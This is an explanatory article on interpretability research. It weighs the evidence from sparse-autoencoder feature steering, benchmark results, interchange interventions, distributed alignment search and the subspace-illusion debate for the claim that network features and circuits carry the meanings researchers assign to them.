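The researchers trained the SAEs on activations from the middle of the model. The largest SAE had about 34 million features, although roughly 65% of them were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. One of the remaining features was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to pictures of the bridge and to the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

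To steer the model, Templeton and colleagues split each activation x into the SAE's reconstruction and the error that remained. They "clamped" one feature, which means fixing its strength at a chosen value c, then rebuilt the activation and added the error back. Everything else cancels out, so the new activation is

x′ = x + (c − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

where fᵢ(x) is the feature's natural strength and dᵢ is its direction. Clamping is therefore ordinary steering with an amount that varies from token to token. Where the feature is inactive, it adds c times the direction. The researchers did this at every token.

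They measured c in multiples of the feature's highest strength on the SAE's training data, and usually had to go beyond the natural range to get interesting results. Most of their experiments used values between −10 and 10. Values around ±100 typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. They suspect that a single feature needs such extreme values because related features would normally be active with it.

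With the bridge feature set to ten times its maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. Anthropic let the public talk to a steered version, called Golden Gate Claude, for a day in May 2024. In another experiment, the model was asked for the best way to get to a nearby grocery store. It normally advised walking, but with a transport feature set to five times its maximum, it advised walking across the bridge.

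When the researchers amplified a feature for code errors on correct code, the model invented an error message. When they made the feature strongly negative on faulty code, the model predicted what the code would have produced without the bug. Activating a feature for addition made the model treat code that did something else as if it added numbers.

Templeton and colleagues called these results "compelling evidence that our interpretations of features line up with how they are used". They had labeled each feature using only the inputs that activated it, then intervened where it was inactive, so the labels could have failed to predict the effects. This is better evidence than if they had written the labels after seeing the effects, but the paper presents selected successes and does not report how often steering failed.

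They also compared SAE features with directions found more simply, by subtracting the average activation on one or two negative examples from the average on one or two positive ones. The simpler directions steered about as well in two of seven cases, and only the SAE features worked in the other five. But the researchers had chosen these seven cases because SAE steering worked in them, and they acknowledge that simpler methods might do as well or better with more examples.

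### The replication on Llama 3.1

Outside researchers could not inspect Claude, so *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) repeated the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The paper used public SAEs for all 32 layers, with about 32,000 features each, and feature labels written by a language model.

A later study reproduced the basic findings. A coffee feature in layer 18 was active on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese, and its activity rose as test sentences became more relevant to coffee. Amplifying it made the model name coffee as its favourite drink. Suppressing it removed coffee from a sentence about a Swedish breakfast item grown in Brazil. Features for more abstract concepts (sadness, hypothetical statements and lists) also steered the model as their labels implied.

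Other features did not behave so predictably. These are some of the results:

| Feature label | Start of the sentence | Strength | First answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee and related terms | "My favorite drink is" | 2 | coffee (normally a margarita) |
| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | 5 | coffee |
| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | 6 or 8 | hot tea |
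| Tennis and related terms | "My favorite sport is" | 1 | soccer (normally baseball) |
| Tennis and related terms | "My favorite sport is" | 2 | tennis |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | "An example for a bird is" | 2, 5 or 10 | American robin (normally a hummingbird) |

These strengths multiply the feature's direction, not its maximum activity, so they aren't comparable to those in the Claude experiments. Some features had no visible effect below 10. Steering worked best in middle layers. It tended to make the output chaotic in early layers and to have little effect in late ones. Three features in different layers were all labeled "references to coffee" but had different patterns of activity and different effects.

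The feature that gives the paper its title was one of these three. It responded to "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin". Another feature, labeled as relating to hazards and influential experiences, responded to the word "exposure" even in a passage about photography, and suppressing it removed the word there as well. In both cases the label was wrong but the feature's activity and steering effect agreed, so steering can help correct a label as well as confirm one.

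Ronge and colleagues did not estimate how common such failures are, and they say that their examples are not representative. The tennis result is hard to interpret because they sampled the answers with some randomness and one fixed seed, so a small push in almost any direction might have turned "baseball" into "soccer". They could have tested this by adding random vectors of the same length. The pigeon result is more informative because the robin appeared at three steering strengths.

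### AxBench and its reply

A benchmark can replace selected examples with average scores. In 2025, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench, which tests methods for making a language model include a given concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on three things: whether it includes the concept (C), follows the instruction (I) and is fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

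3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

which is 0 if any rating is 0. A model that responds to a request for a recipe by describing itself as a bridge might get 2 for the concept and 2 for fluency, but if it gets 0 for the instruction, its overall score is 0.

Wu and colleagues found that SAEs did worse than simple alternatives, and that asking the model to include the concept worked best. These results matter for choosing a steering method, but the success of prompting isn't evidence against a feature, because a prompt also acts through the network's internal variables and may well use the same ones. The SAEs' low scores are more relevant, because if a feature's label describes what it contributes to the output, amplifying the feature should usually produce that concept.

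Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs because of how it labelled features and set their strength. They replaced the labels with tags that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they tested whether the share of a post's tokens that activated the feature predicted the tag. They discarded features that seemed to have little effect on the output and kept up to 50 of the best matches. They also chose a separate strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one setting for all.

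With these changes, SAE steering came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights. SAE steering still did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions.

The two sets of results are compatible because AxBench measured how well features steer when researchers rely on existing labels, while Jørgensen and Hansen selected features that matched a tag well and showed some sign of an effect. Their results show that SAEs contain features that steer well, but not that a typical feature does. They also took the LoRA score from AxBench, which tested different concepts, so their comparison with LoRA is only approximate.

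In one version of the method, the researchers selected features only by how well their activity matched the tags, not by their effect on the output. These features still produced the tagged concepts surprisingly well. As with Golden Gate Claude, what activated a feature predicted what it did to the output.

### Interpretability scores as predictors of steering

If steering works because features have the meanings in their labels, SAEs with more accurate labels should be better at steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, using 90 SAEs that covered three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. They gave each SAE an auto-interpretability score and an AxBench-based steering score, then compared the two rankings.

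They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. τ was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better in about 65% of pairs of SAEs. Agreement was strongest (0.54) for the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token, and the least sparse SAEs showed no clear relationship. Jørgensen and Hansen, by contrast, found signs that less sparse SAEs can also steer well.

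The researchers then selected features by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token. This measure ignores what the feature means. Average steering scores rose from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, depending on the model, which is still low on a scale that goes up to 2. The agreement between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, not statistically distinguishable from zero.

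The paper concludes that the relationship disappears among the features that steer best. The selection procedure may have contributed to this result. The researchers tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the one with the best steering score, so some of the remaining differences between SAEs could be due to chance. The abstract also says the relationship can become negative, but none of the negative values was statistically significant. The only significant value after selection was 0.47, for TopK SAEs.

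The study also compares averages for whole SAEs, so it does not show whether features with accurate labels steer better than others in the same SAE. Comparing individual features may not be enough either, since *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that random subsets of highly ranked features sometimes steer better than the top-ranked ones used together.

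One reason to expect a weak relationship is that the features that detect a concept in the input tend to be different from the ones that promote it in the output, as Dana Arad and colleagues found in 2025. A feature that detects coffee may get a high auto-interpretability score because its activity is easy to predict, but have little influence on whether the model writes about coffee. This is a problem for using steering to confirm labels, since a detector could fail the test even though its label is correct and the network uses it for something other than producing the concept.

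### Whether steering one concept moves others

AxBench checks whether the target concept appears but not which other concepts change. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used four concepts that they could label exactly: active or passive voice, past or present tense, sentiment, and subject area. They generated about 383,000 sentences from a grammar that let them control how often the concepts occurred together, then tested SAEs for Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

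The features looked well separated when judged by their activity. Most responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread across many features, and predicting it well took at least ten. This suggested that steering with one feature would mainly affect its own concept. The researchers picked the feature with the largest estimated effect on each concept, clamped it at five times its maximum, and used probes on the final layer to measure how every concept changed.

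The target concept moved in the expected direction, but so did many unrelated ones. The researchers defined selectivity as

selectivity = change in the target / total change in the other concepts

using the size of each change in log probability. The average was about 0.3 in most settings, so the changes in the other concepts added up to about three times the change in the target. The total covers all the values of the other concepts, such as "past tense" and "science". If there are eight of these, each changes by about 40% as much as the target on average. A few features were much more selective.

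Mueller and colleagues also amplified pairs of features together. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. Suppose amplifying one feature raises the positive-sentiment score by 2 and the past-tense score by 1, and amplifying another raises the past-tense score by 3. Amplifying both would raise the past-tense score by 4. The paper calls such features disjoint, meaning that they don't interfere with each other's effects. But they are not independent, because researchers can't use the first feature to change sentiment without also changing tense.

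The paper rightly treats these side effects as a failure to manipulate concepts independently, but they do not necessarily show that the SAE found the wrong features. Although the concepts were unrelated in some of the generated datasets, the language models had learned from ordinary text, in which scientific writing may use the passive voice more often. If a model's later layers use "science" to predict the passive, amplifying a correct science feature should also make the passive more likely. To distinguish this from a badly chosen direction, researchers need to predict which other concepts should change.

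### Changing a fact away from where it was found

Researchers sometimes cite successful edits as evidence of where a network stores something. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Peter Hase and colleagues, tested this inference on factual knowledge in GPT-J, an open language model. Earlier work had located facts by causal tracing, in which researchers add noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "the Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer completes the sentence correctly. They then restore the original activation at one layer at a time to see which layers bring back the right answer.

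The same earlier work had edited weights in the layers that tracing picked out, and the success of the edits seemed to confirm that tracing had located the facts correctly. Hase and colleagues compared tracing results with edit success for individual facts and found almost no relationship. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had not located the fact, and the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result did.

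Both results can be right because tracing shows where restoring information is enough to recover the answer, while an edit only has to insert new information where later layers will use it. Suppose layer 5 normally retrieves that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. An edit in layer 3 could add "Rome" strongly enough to override what layer 5 adds, and the model would answer "Rome" even though layer 3 normally plays no part in retrieving the city.

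Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch made a related objection in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025). They studied attention heads that earlier work had linked to truthful answers. They trained the best edit they could find at a given set of heads, rather than using a fixed steering direction. Edits at randomly chosen heads could be as effective as training the whole model to be truthful. If almost any location works after enough optimisation, success at one location is very weak evidence that the behaviour is located there.

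This objection applies less directly to Golden Gate Claude. The SAE learned the bridge direction from activations alone, without being trained to make the model talk about bridges. Templeton and colleagues chose only which feature to steer and how strongly. They therefore had much less freedom to force a success, though they still had some because they could choose from millions of features.

### From controlling a feature to believing in it

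Despite these problems, it seems natural to think that a feature must be real if turning it up reliably changes the output as expected. Jørgensen and Hansen reason this way when they suggest that successful steering would confirm a feature's "ground truth" label. The philosopher Ian Hacking made a well-known, similar argument about electrons in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). Physicists had changed the electric charge of a small metal ball by spraying it with electrons or positrons, and Hacking concluded that these particles were real because physicists could spray them.

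Hacking's condition was stricter than this slogan implies. He thought scientists were committed to a thing's existence when they used it as a tool to investigate something else, but not when they experimented on it. Amplifying the bridge feature to see what it does is only an experiment on the feature. A researcher would come closer to Hacking's condition by using a feature with well-understood effects to study another part of the network. For example, activating the addition feature on many programs might reveal which later components calculate the sum.

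The comparison with electrons also fails because people could reasonably doubt that electrons existed, whereas nobody doubts that a direction in activation space exists. Any list of d numbers defines one, and researchers can add it to the activations whether or not the network uses it. They can still doubt whether the network computes with the direction and whether its label is right. Hacking defended the existence of entities while remaining cautious about theories of them, and a claim about a feature's role in a network is closer to a theory.

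Another argument for realism, the no-miracles argument associated with Hilary Putnam, tries to support theories as well. It holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi adapted it to interpretability in 2025. The argument can start from the success of either the network or the researcher. If a network does well on new inputs, it would be surprising if it had learned nothing about the structure of its subject. This is a reason to expect that there is something to find, but it doesn't favour any particular list of features. An argument for a particular list has to start from the researcher's success. If a researcher labels a feature from its activity alone and the label correctly predicts the effect of steering, it would be a strange coincidence if the label were wrong.

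The second version depends on ruling out other explanations for why steering succeeds, and there are at least three. The direction might only partly overlap with one that the network uses. Korznikov and colleagues' dictionaries could edit Gemma as well as fully trained ones, even though each direction had to stay close to a random starting point. The direction might also raise the probability of words such as "bridge" almost directly, because a transformer's layers add their results to a running total from which the model predicts the next word. The feature would then affect which words the model produces without taking part in any reasoning about bridges. Finally, the direction might act through a connection that is inactive on natural inputs.

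Direction 3 in the three-unit network, where the hidden state is (s, s, 0) and y = h₁ + 2·h₃, is an example of the last possibility. The bridge feature, by contrast, is active on mentions of the bridge, and Templeton and colleagues checked both its activity and its effect. But a direction can pass both checks without the network using it. For example, directions 2 and 3 add up to (0, 1, 1). On natural inputs, the strength along this direction is h₂ + h₃ = s, so it tracks s perfectly. Adding half of it to the hidden state raises y by 1. Yet setting units 2 and 3 to zero on a natural input leaves y unchanged, because the network computes y from unit 1.

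The example shows that a direction can be readable on natural inputs and change the output when amplified, even if the network doesn't use it to produce its normal output. It doesn't show that SAE features are usually like this. An SAE trained on this network would not find the combined direction, because including a unit that never varies would not lower its training loss.

A success is also weaker evidence for a label when successes are common. Suppose the network uses 10% of labelled features as their labels imply, and amplifying these gives the expected result 80% of the time. Amplifying the other features also gives the expected result 20% of the time, for reasons like those above. Out of 1,000 features, 80 with correct labels and 180 with incorrect ones would succeed, so a success raises the probability that a label is right from 10% to about 31%. These rates are invented, but researchers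 need estimates of the real ones before they can treat a successful demonstration as confirmation, and selected examples do not provide them.

### Stronger evidence than a successful demonstration

Removing a feature on inputs where it is naturally active improves on steering because it tests something the network was already doing. Templeton and colleagues did this for the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which Claude completes with "Sacramento". The features whose removal hurt this answer most included those for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. Some of these were far from the most active. The Lakers feature, for instance, ranked 70th.

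The researchers then tested specificity by asking for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, which requires knowing the team but not the state. The features for Bryant and the Lakers mattered most to the answer, "Boston", while those for California and Los Angeles had little effect. If the California feature had merely encouraged the model to write about places or basketball, it could have affected this answer as well as the earlier one. Because it mattered mainly when the question involved the state, this test is stronger evidence that a feature plays a role in the model's reasoning than the bridge demonstration is. However, Templeton and colleagues describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked and found less informative features on some other prompts.

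Researchers can also test a feature's proposed role by predicting side effects before they steer. If steering with a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" makes the model talk about the bridge, the feature might represent the bridge or only promote bridge-related words. The code-error feature allows a better test. If the model uses it to represent that a program contains a bug, suppressing it should make the model continue as if the program were correct, and it did. A direction that only promoted or suppressed words about errors would not obviously lead the model to work out the result of the corrected program. Researchers could get more evidence of this kind by listing in advance which other concepts should change and by roughly how much. For the science feature, an increase in the passive voice would support the proposed role if researchers had predicted it from the model's training text,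 and count against it if they had predicted no change.

Testing a feature on new kinds of input can rule out narrower explanations. Templeton and colleagues steered Claude in conversations using an SAE trained on text that did not include that conversation format, so the effects do not depend on the exact kind of text used to train the SAE. Ronge and colleagues' coffee feature was active in three languages, but the feature for "coff" shows why activity on a few familiar examples is not enough to establish what a feature represents. To test whether a feature represents coffee or only the letters "coff", a researcher could suppress it in one sentence about a coffin and another about espresso. If it represents coffee, suppressing it should affect the espresso sentence but not the coffin sentence.

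## Interchange interventions: testing a stated algorithm inside a network

A label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" lets researchers predict only loosely what steering will do. They can make stricter predictions if they first write down the algorithm they think the network runs. They then change a variable in the algorithm, make what should be the same change in the network, and check whether the two outputs still agree.

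### Adding three numbers

A post from the Stanford AI Lab uses a network with three hidden units, L1, L2 and L3, that always correctly sums three input numbers. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate value S1, keeps the third number separate, and then adds it to S1. Correct sums don't support this hypothesis over any other order of addition, because every order gives the same answers.

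The researcher first runs the algorithm on two inputs. On [1, 3, 5], S1 is 4 and the output is 9. On [4, 5, 6], S1 is 9 and the output is 15. The researcher then runs the algorithm on [1, 3, 5] again but sets S1 to 9, its value in the second run. The output becomes 9 + 5 = 14, which is not the correct sum for either input.

Suppose the researcher suspects that L3 holds S1. They record L3 while the network processes [4, 5, 6], then run the network on [1, 3, 5] with L3 set to the recorded value. In this interchange intervention, [1, 3, 5] is the base input and [4, 5, 6] is the source. The hypothesis predicts 14, and most alternatives predict something else:

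| What L3 contributes to the sum | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| nothing | 9 |
| the second number | 11 |
| the first number | 12 |
| the second and third numbers | 12 |
| the first and second numbers | 14 |
| all three numbers | 15 |

A researcher who had predicted only that the swap would raise the output could have ruled out nothing but the first row.

A successful swap shows that L3 affects the output as S1 would, but not that the network has already added the first two numbers by that point. If L3 were a group of units, it might carry the two numbers separately, and the network might add them later. The swap would then give 4 + 5 + 5, which is also 14.

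A different output would count against the combination of this algorithm and this location, but the network might still compute S1 and store it in L1 or across several units. The Stanford AI Lab acknowledges that large models have an astronomical number of possible locations, and that someone who tests the wrong ones can miss a structure that is there.

### Causal abstraction and interchange intervention accuracy

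If every such swap gives matching results, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define this for one variable at a time. Let A be the algorithm, N the network, V a variable in A, and Π(V) the part of the network that is supposed to play its role. Write A(b; V ← s) for the algorithm's output on base b when V has the value it takes on source s, and N(b; Π(V) ← s) for the network's output after the matching swap. The condition is that, for every b and s,

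A(b; V ← s) = κ(N(b; Π(V) ← s))

where κ translates the network's output into the algorithm's terms, for example by picking the most probable answer.

Few networks meet this condition exactly, so researchers report the share of swaps that do. With n possible inputs, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is

IIA = (1/n²) Σ_b Σ_s 1[A(b; V ← s) = κ(N(b; Π(V) ← s))]

where 1[·] is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. For most tasks n² is far too large, and researchers sample pairs at random. If the base and the source were always the same input, the swaps would change nothing and IIA would reduce to ordinary accuracy, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction*.

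A tiny network from the 2022 paper shows how far the two can differ. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. The algorithm keeps the two inputs as separate variables and then checks both. The network has two hidden units,

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. It is right on all four inputs. Now take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, and swap the first variable. The algorithm has 1 and 1, so it answers "true". The network has h₁ = 0.45 and h₂ = 0.5, which add up to 0.95, so it answers "false". The mismatch arises because each unit carries a little of the other input. Over both variables and all 16 ordered pairs of inputs, 26 of the 32 swaps agree, for an IIA of 81.25%.

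That IIA is less impressive than it sounds, because the algorithm outputs "true" after only 8 of the 32 swaps. A network that always output "false" would score 75%. An IIA, like the scores for sparse autoencoders, therefore means little without a baseline.

### Distributed alignment search

In a language model, a variable may lie along a direction that combines many units, and swapping single units would then miss it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which subspace to swap. As Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, the method multiplies the activation h by an invertible matrix W and assigns the first k entries of the result to the variable. It takes those entries from the source run and the rest from the base run, then converts the result back with W⁻¹. When the variable has a single direction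 v of length one, and W is a rotation, the new activation is

h_new = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

This replaces how far the base activation extends along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged.

To find W, researchers first use the algorithm to work out the correct output after each swap. They then adjust W by gradient descent, keeping the network fixed, to maximize the probability of that output. They report the IIA on pairs they did not use in training.

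A low IIA on new pairs counts against the claim that a linear subspace of the chosen size, at the chosen layer, carries the variable. The variable could still be in another layer, or the training could have failed to find the subspace. A high IIA is harder to interpret because the search was looking for whatever would produce the right output. This is the same worry that Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch raised about optimised edits. (It grows as the maps become more flexible, since unrestricted nonlinear ones may align almost any algorithm with a network.)

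### Causal scrubbing

In an interchange intervention, the researcher changes a variable and predicts how the output will change. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead replaces activations in ways that should not affect the output. The researcher states which inputs are interchangeable for each activation, then swaps in values from randomly chosen interchangeable inputs throughout the network.

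Suppose a researcher hypothesizes that, in the addition network, L3 matters only through the sum of the first two numbers, L1 only through the third number, and L2 not at all. While running the network on [1, 3, 5], the researcher could replace L3 with its value from [2, 2, 9], L1 with its value from [7, 0, 5], and L2 with its value from any input. The output should still be 9. If it changes, the network depends on something the hypothesis treats as irrelevant.

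The test does not detect the opposite mistake. If the researcher claimed that every unit depends on the exact values of all three numbers, replacements could come only from [1, 3, 5] itself, so nothing would change and the hypothesis would pass. Passing is therefore better evidence when a hypothesis allows many replacements.

### The subspace illusion

DAS can also find a direction that passes every swap even though the signal normally travels elsewhere. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrated this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with the three-unit network from earlier, though they numbered its units differently. In the earlier numbering, h = (s, s, 0) and y = h₁ + 2·h₃, so the signal passes through unit 1.

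Take the direction v = (0, 1, 1)/√2 and patch from s = 1 into s = 0:

1. The source activation is (1, 1, 0), which extends 1/√2 along v. The base activation is (0, 0, 0), which extends 0.
2. The patch adds the difference times v, which is (1/√2)·(0, 1, 1)/√2 = (0, 0.5, 0.5).
3. The output is 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.

Patching direction 1 would give the same output. Patching the other way, from s = 0 into s = 1, changes the hidden state to (1, 0.5, −0.5) and the output to 1 − 1 = 0, which is also correct. When the source and base are the same, nothing changes. The IIA is therefore 100%.

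Patching along direction 2 alone or direction 3 alone leaves y unchanged. Patching along v adds half of the difference in unit 2 between the runs to unit 3. Makelov and colleagues call direction 2 causally disconnected, because it does not affect y, and direction 3 dormant, because it is always zero on natural inputs. They argue that the patch creates a pathway instead of finding an existing one.

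Patching units 2 and 3 in full changes the hidden state to (0, 1, 0) but leaves y unchanged, although patching a single direction in the plane they span changed y completely. The full patch also includes the perpendicular direction, (0, 1, −1)/√2, whose equal and opposite effect cancels that of the first.

Language models have room for such combinations. An MLP block in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its internal activation don't affect its output. Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the name-prediction task, where one variable is which of the two names comes first. They used DAS to find one direction for this variable inside the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had not found to contribute much to the circuit. They found another in the residual stream after layer 8 (the running total to which the layers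 add their results). They then removed the disconnected part of each direction and patched again.

| What was patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
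| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of 100% erases the model's preference for the right name, and a larger fall reverses it. As in the small network, patching one direction in the MLP had a sizeable effect, even though patching the whole activation slightly helped the model. Removing the disconnected part of each direction also eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect, while the residual stream direction kept about 90% of its effect.

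Dormant pathways may explain why Peter Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing had not located them. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction in an MLP is approximately equivalent to a simple kind of weight edit, so an edit could also work by activating such a pathway.

### The reply, and what remains in dispute

Some of the developers of DAS reject the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information. They also argue that the test for illusions would reject the correct direction in the three-unit network.

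Their argument uses the split into disconnected and connected parts. The output weights are (1, 0, 2), so y depends only on how far the hidden state extends along (1, 0, 2). The part of direction 1 along that vector is (0.2, 0, 0.4). Wu and colleagues patch with this shorter vector and find that only 20% of the original effect remains. By this test, direction 1 would be an illusion too.

The 20% figure depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. The same calculation leaves the combined direction with 40% of its effect, so the wrong direction would score as more genuine on the test. Makelov and colleagues describe their test as patching along the subspace that a vector spans, which means rescaling the vector to length one. Both directions then keep 100% of their effect. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to strengthen their objection, but in this network the rescaled test no longer rejects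 direction 1. It also fails to detect the illusion, so neither version of the test is useful here. The test did separate the two directions in GPT-2, where far more than one dimension of the MLP activation affects later layers.

Their deeper objection is that linear algebra has no preferred axes. The value of 2·h₃ equals (h₂ + h₃) − (h₂ − h₃), so the output formula can also be written as

y = h₁ + (h₂ + h₃) − (h₂ − h₃)

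On natural inputs this is s + s − s, so in this description the combined direction carries one copy of s, which another copy cancels. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between the directions is artificial in the small network, because rotating the axes can give the combined direction the role of direction 1. They don't think this argument applies to the cases in language models, where the rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP block and the residual stream. They also find it implausible that every MLP between two communicating components contains copies of the variable that exactly cancel.

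Causal scrubbing doesn't settle this either. If the researcher keeps the combined direction from the original run and takes everything else from another input with value s′, the output is s + s′ − s′ = s, so the hypothesis passes. The hypothesis fails if the researcher draws h₁ and h₂ − h₃ from inputs with different values, but doing this means assuming that they are separate parts of the network, which is what the two sides disagree about.

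The evidence from GPT-2 is also contested. Wu and colleagues say that reversing 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing, since they routinely see much higher IIAs. They add that the logit difference can fall by half without changing an answer, for example when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. This example is less worrying for GPT-2, which normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1, because a 46.7% fall in the logit difference reduces those odds to about 6 to 1. The direction therefore has a real effect, although a researcher who judged directions by IIA would have rejected it.

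In their experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction could simply make the model return the source's answer, and would probably not work for other facts.

When they repeated the name-prediction analysis, they also found an IIA of about 4% in the layer 8 MLP and 70% in the residual stream after that layer. Most of the information came through the layer's attention heads. Leaving out heads 6 and 10, both in the published circuit, lowered the IIA most, but those two heads alone gave an IIA below 20%. The DAS results matched the circuit on which heads mattered most, but suggest that the variable is more widely spread.

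Both sides accept the algebra and the usefulness of the residual stream direction, but they disagree about whether a pathway that becomes active only under intervention belongs to the network's causal structure. Their experiments don't establish how often a direction like this would get a high IIA on new examples in a real language model. For a researcher studying how the network produces its ordinary output, the practical course is to require more evidence than a successful patch, such as a match between the direction and what earlier components send and later components receive.

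### Activations that no input produces

The patched state (0, 0.5, 0.5) never occurs on a natural input, but that alone is not a reason to reject the patch, because almost every patch takes the network outside its normal range. Patching direction 1, the correct direction, gives (1, 0, 0), which no input produces either.

Grant and colleagues prove that interchange interventions usually take activations outside the region that natural activations fill. Suppose a layer's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. With enough swaps, the same thing happens for any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. They also tested three methods in use: patching along an average difference, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and a version of DAS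 that learns the size of the subspace. They compared the intervened activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two samples of natural activations.

Leaving the natural range is harmless if the deviation doesn't affect later layers. For example, the state (1, 0, 0) differs from the natural state (1, 1, 0) only in unit 2, which has no effect on y. A deviation is harmful when it activates a normally inactive pathway or changes behaviour in ways the experiment doesn't measure. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a given deviation is harmful can depend on the claim being made.

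With the combined direction, for example, the state (0, 0.5, 0.5) differs from (1, 1, 0) by (−1, −0.5, 0.5), which leaves y unchanged because −1 + 2 × 0.5 = 0. This deviation is harmless to the claim that the patched network outputs 1, but not to the claim that v carries the signal, because the output now comes from unit 3. Checking only the final output would miss this, but checking each unit would reveal it, since unit 3 is at 0.5 when its natural value is always 0.

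Unnatural states can also make a hypothesis fail. In the network that answers "true" only for two 1s, all six mismatched swaps put the hidden units in states that no input can reach. These mismatches are good evidence that the units mix the two inputs, but they do not show that the network would make any error in normal use.

To reduce the problem, Grant and colleagues add a term to the training of DAS that keeps patched activations close to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the deviation without lowering the accuracy of the swaps. In synthetic tasks, a version restricted to the directions that matter for behaviour improved results on unfamiliar inputs. They present it as a first step. One reason for caution is that, in the three-unit network, a preference for natural states would exclude the combined direction but favour the diagonal that a sparse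 autoencoder would find, (1, 1, 0)/√2, over direction 1, the correct one. The diagonal also has an IIA of 100%, and patching along it from s = 1 into s = 0 gives (1, 1, 0), a natural state.

### Checking the intermediate steps: a transformer for 2-SAT

IIA compares only final outputs. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that this does not directly test an interpretation's intermediate steps. They propose axioms that cover both outputs and intermediate steps, and apply them to a small transformer trained on a logic problem called 2-SAT.

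A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with two conditions, at least one of which must hold. The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. For example, "(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)" is satisfiable, because x₀ can be true while the other two are false. The researchers used formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables. The trained network was right on 99.76% of test formulas.

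The researchers concluded from the network's attention patterns that the first of its two blocks collects the two conditions of each clause in one place. In the second block, 34 neurons matter to the answer. Each responds to formulas that particular assignments satisfy, and the formulas' five variables have only 32 possible assignments. If any of the 34 neurons is strongly active, the network answers "satisfiable". It appears to test the assignments in parallel.

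To compare this account with the network, the researchers need two translations: α reads symbols, such as a list of clauses, from the activations, and γ turns symbols back into activations. For the first i steps, the axioms require that

Pr[αᵢ(network's state after step i) = interpretation's state after step i] ≥ 1 − ε

Pr[network's answer is unchanged when γᵢ(interpretation's state after step i) replaces its own] ≥ 1 − ε

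where ε is the permitted error rate. Palumbo and colleagues call these conditions equivalence and replaceability. Two further axioms apply the same conditions to each step alone, starting from the network's real state at the previous step. The conditions on the whole chain are needed because errors can add up. If ten steps each fail on a different 5% of inputs, half of all inputs go wrong somewhere.

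The clauses read from the first block's activations matched the interpretation on every test formula, ignoring the order of the two conditions. Replacing the block's activations with activations translated from clauses changed only about 4% of the final answers.

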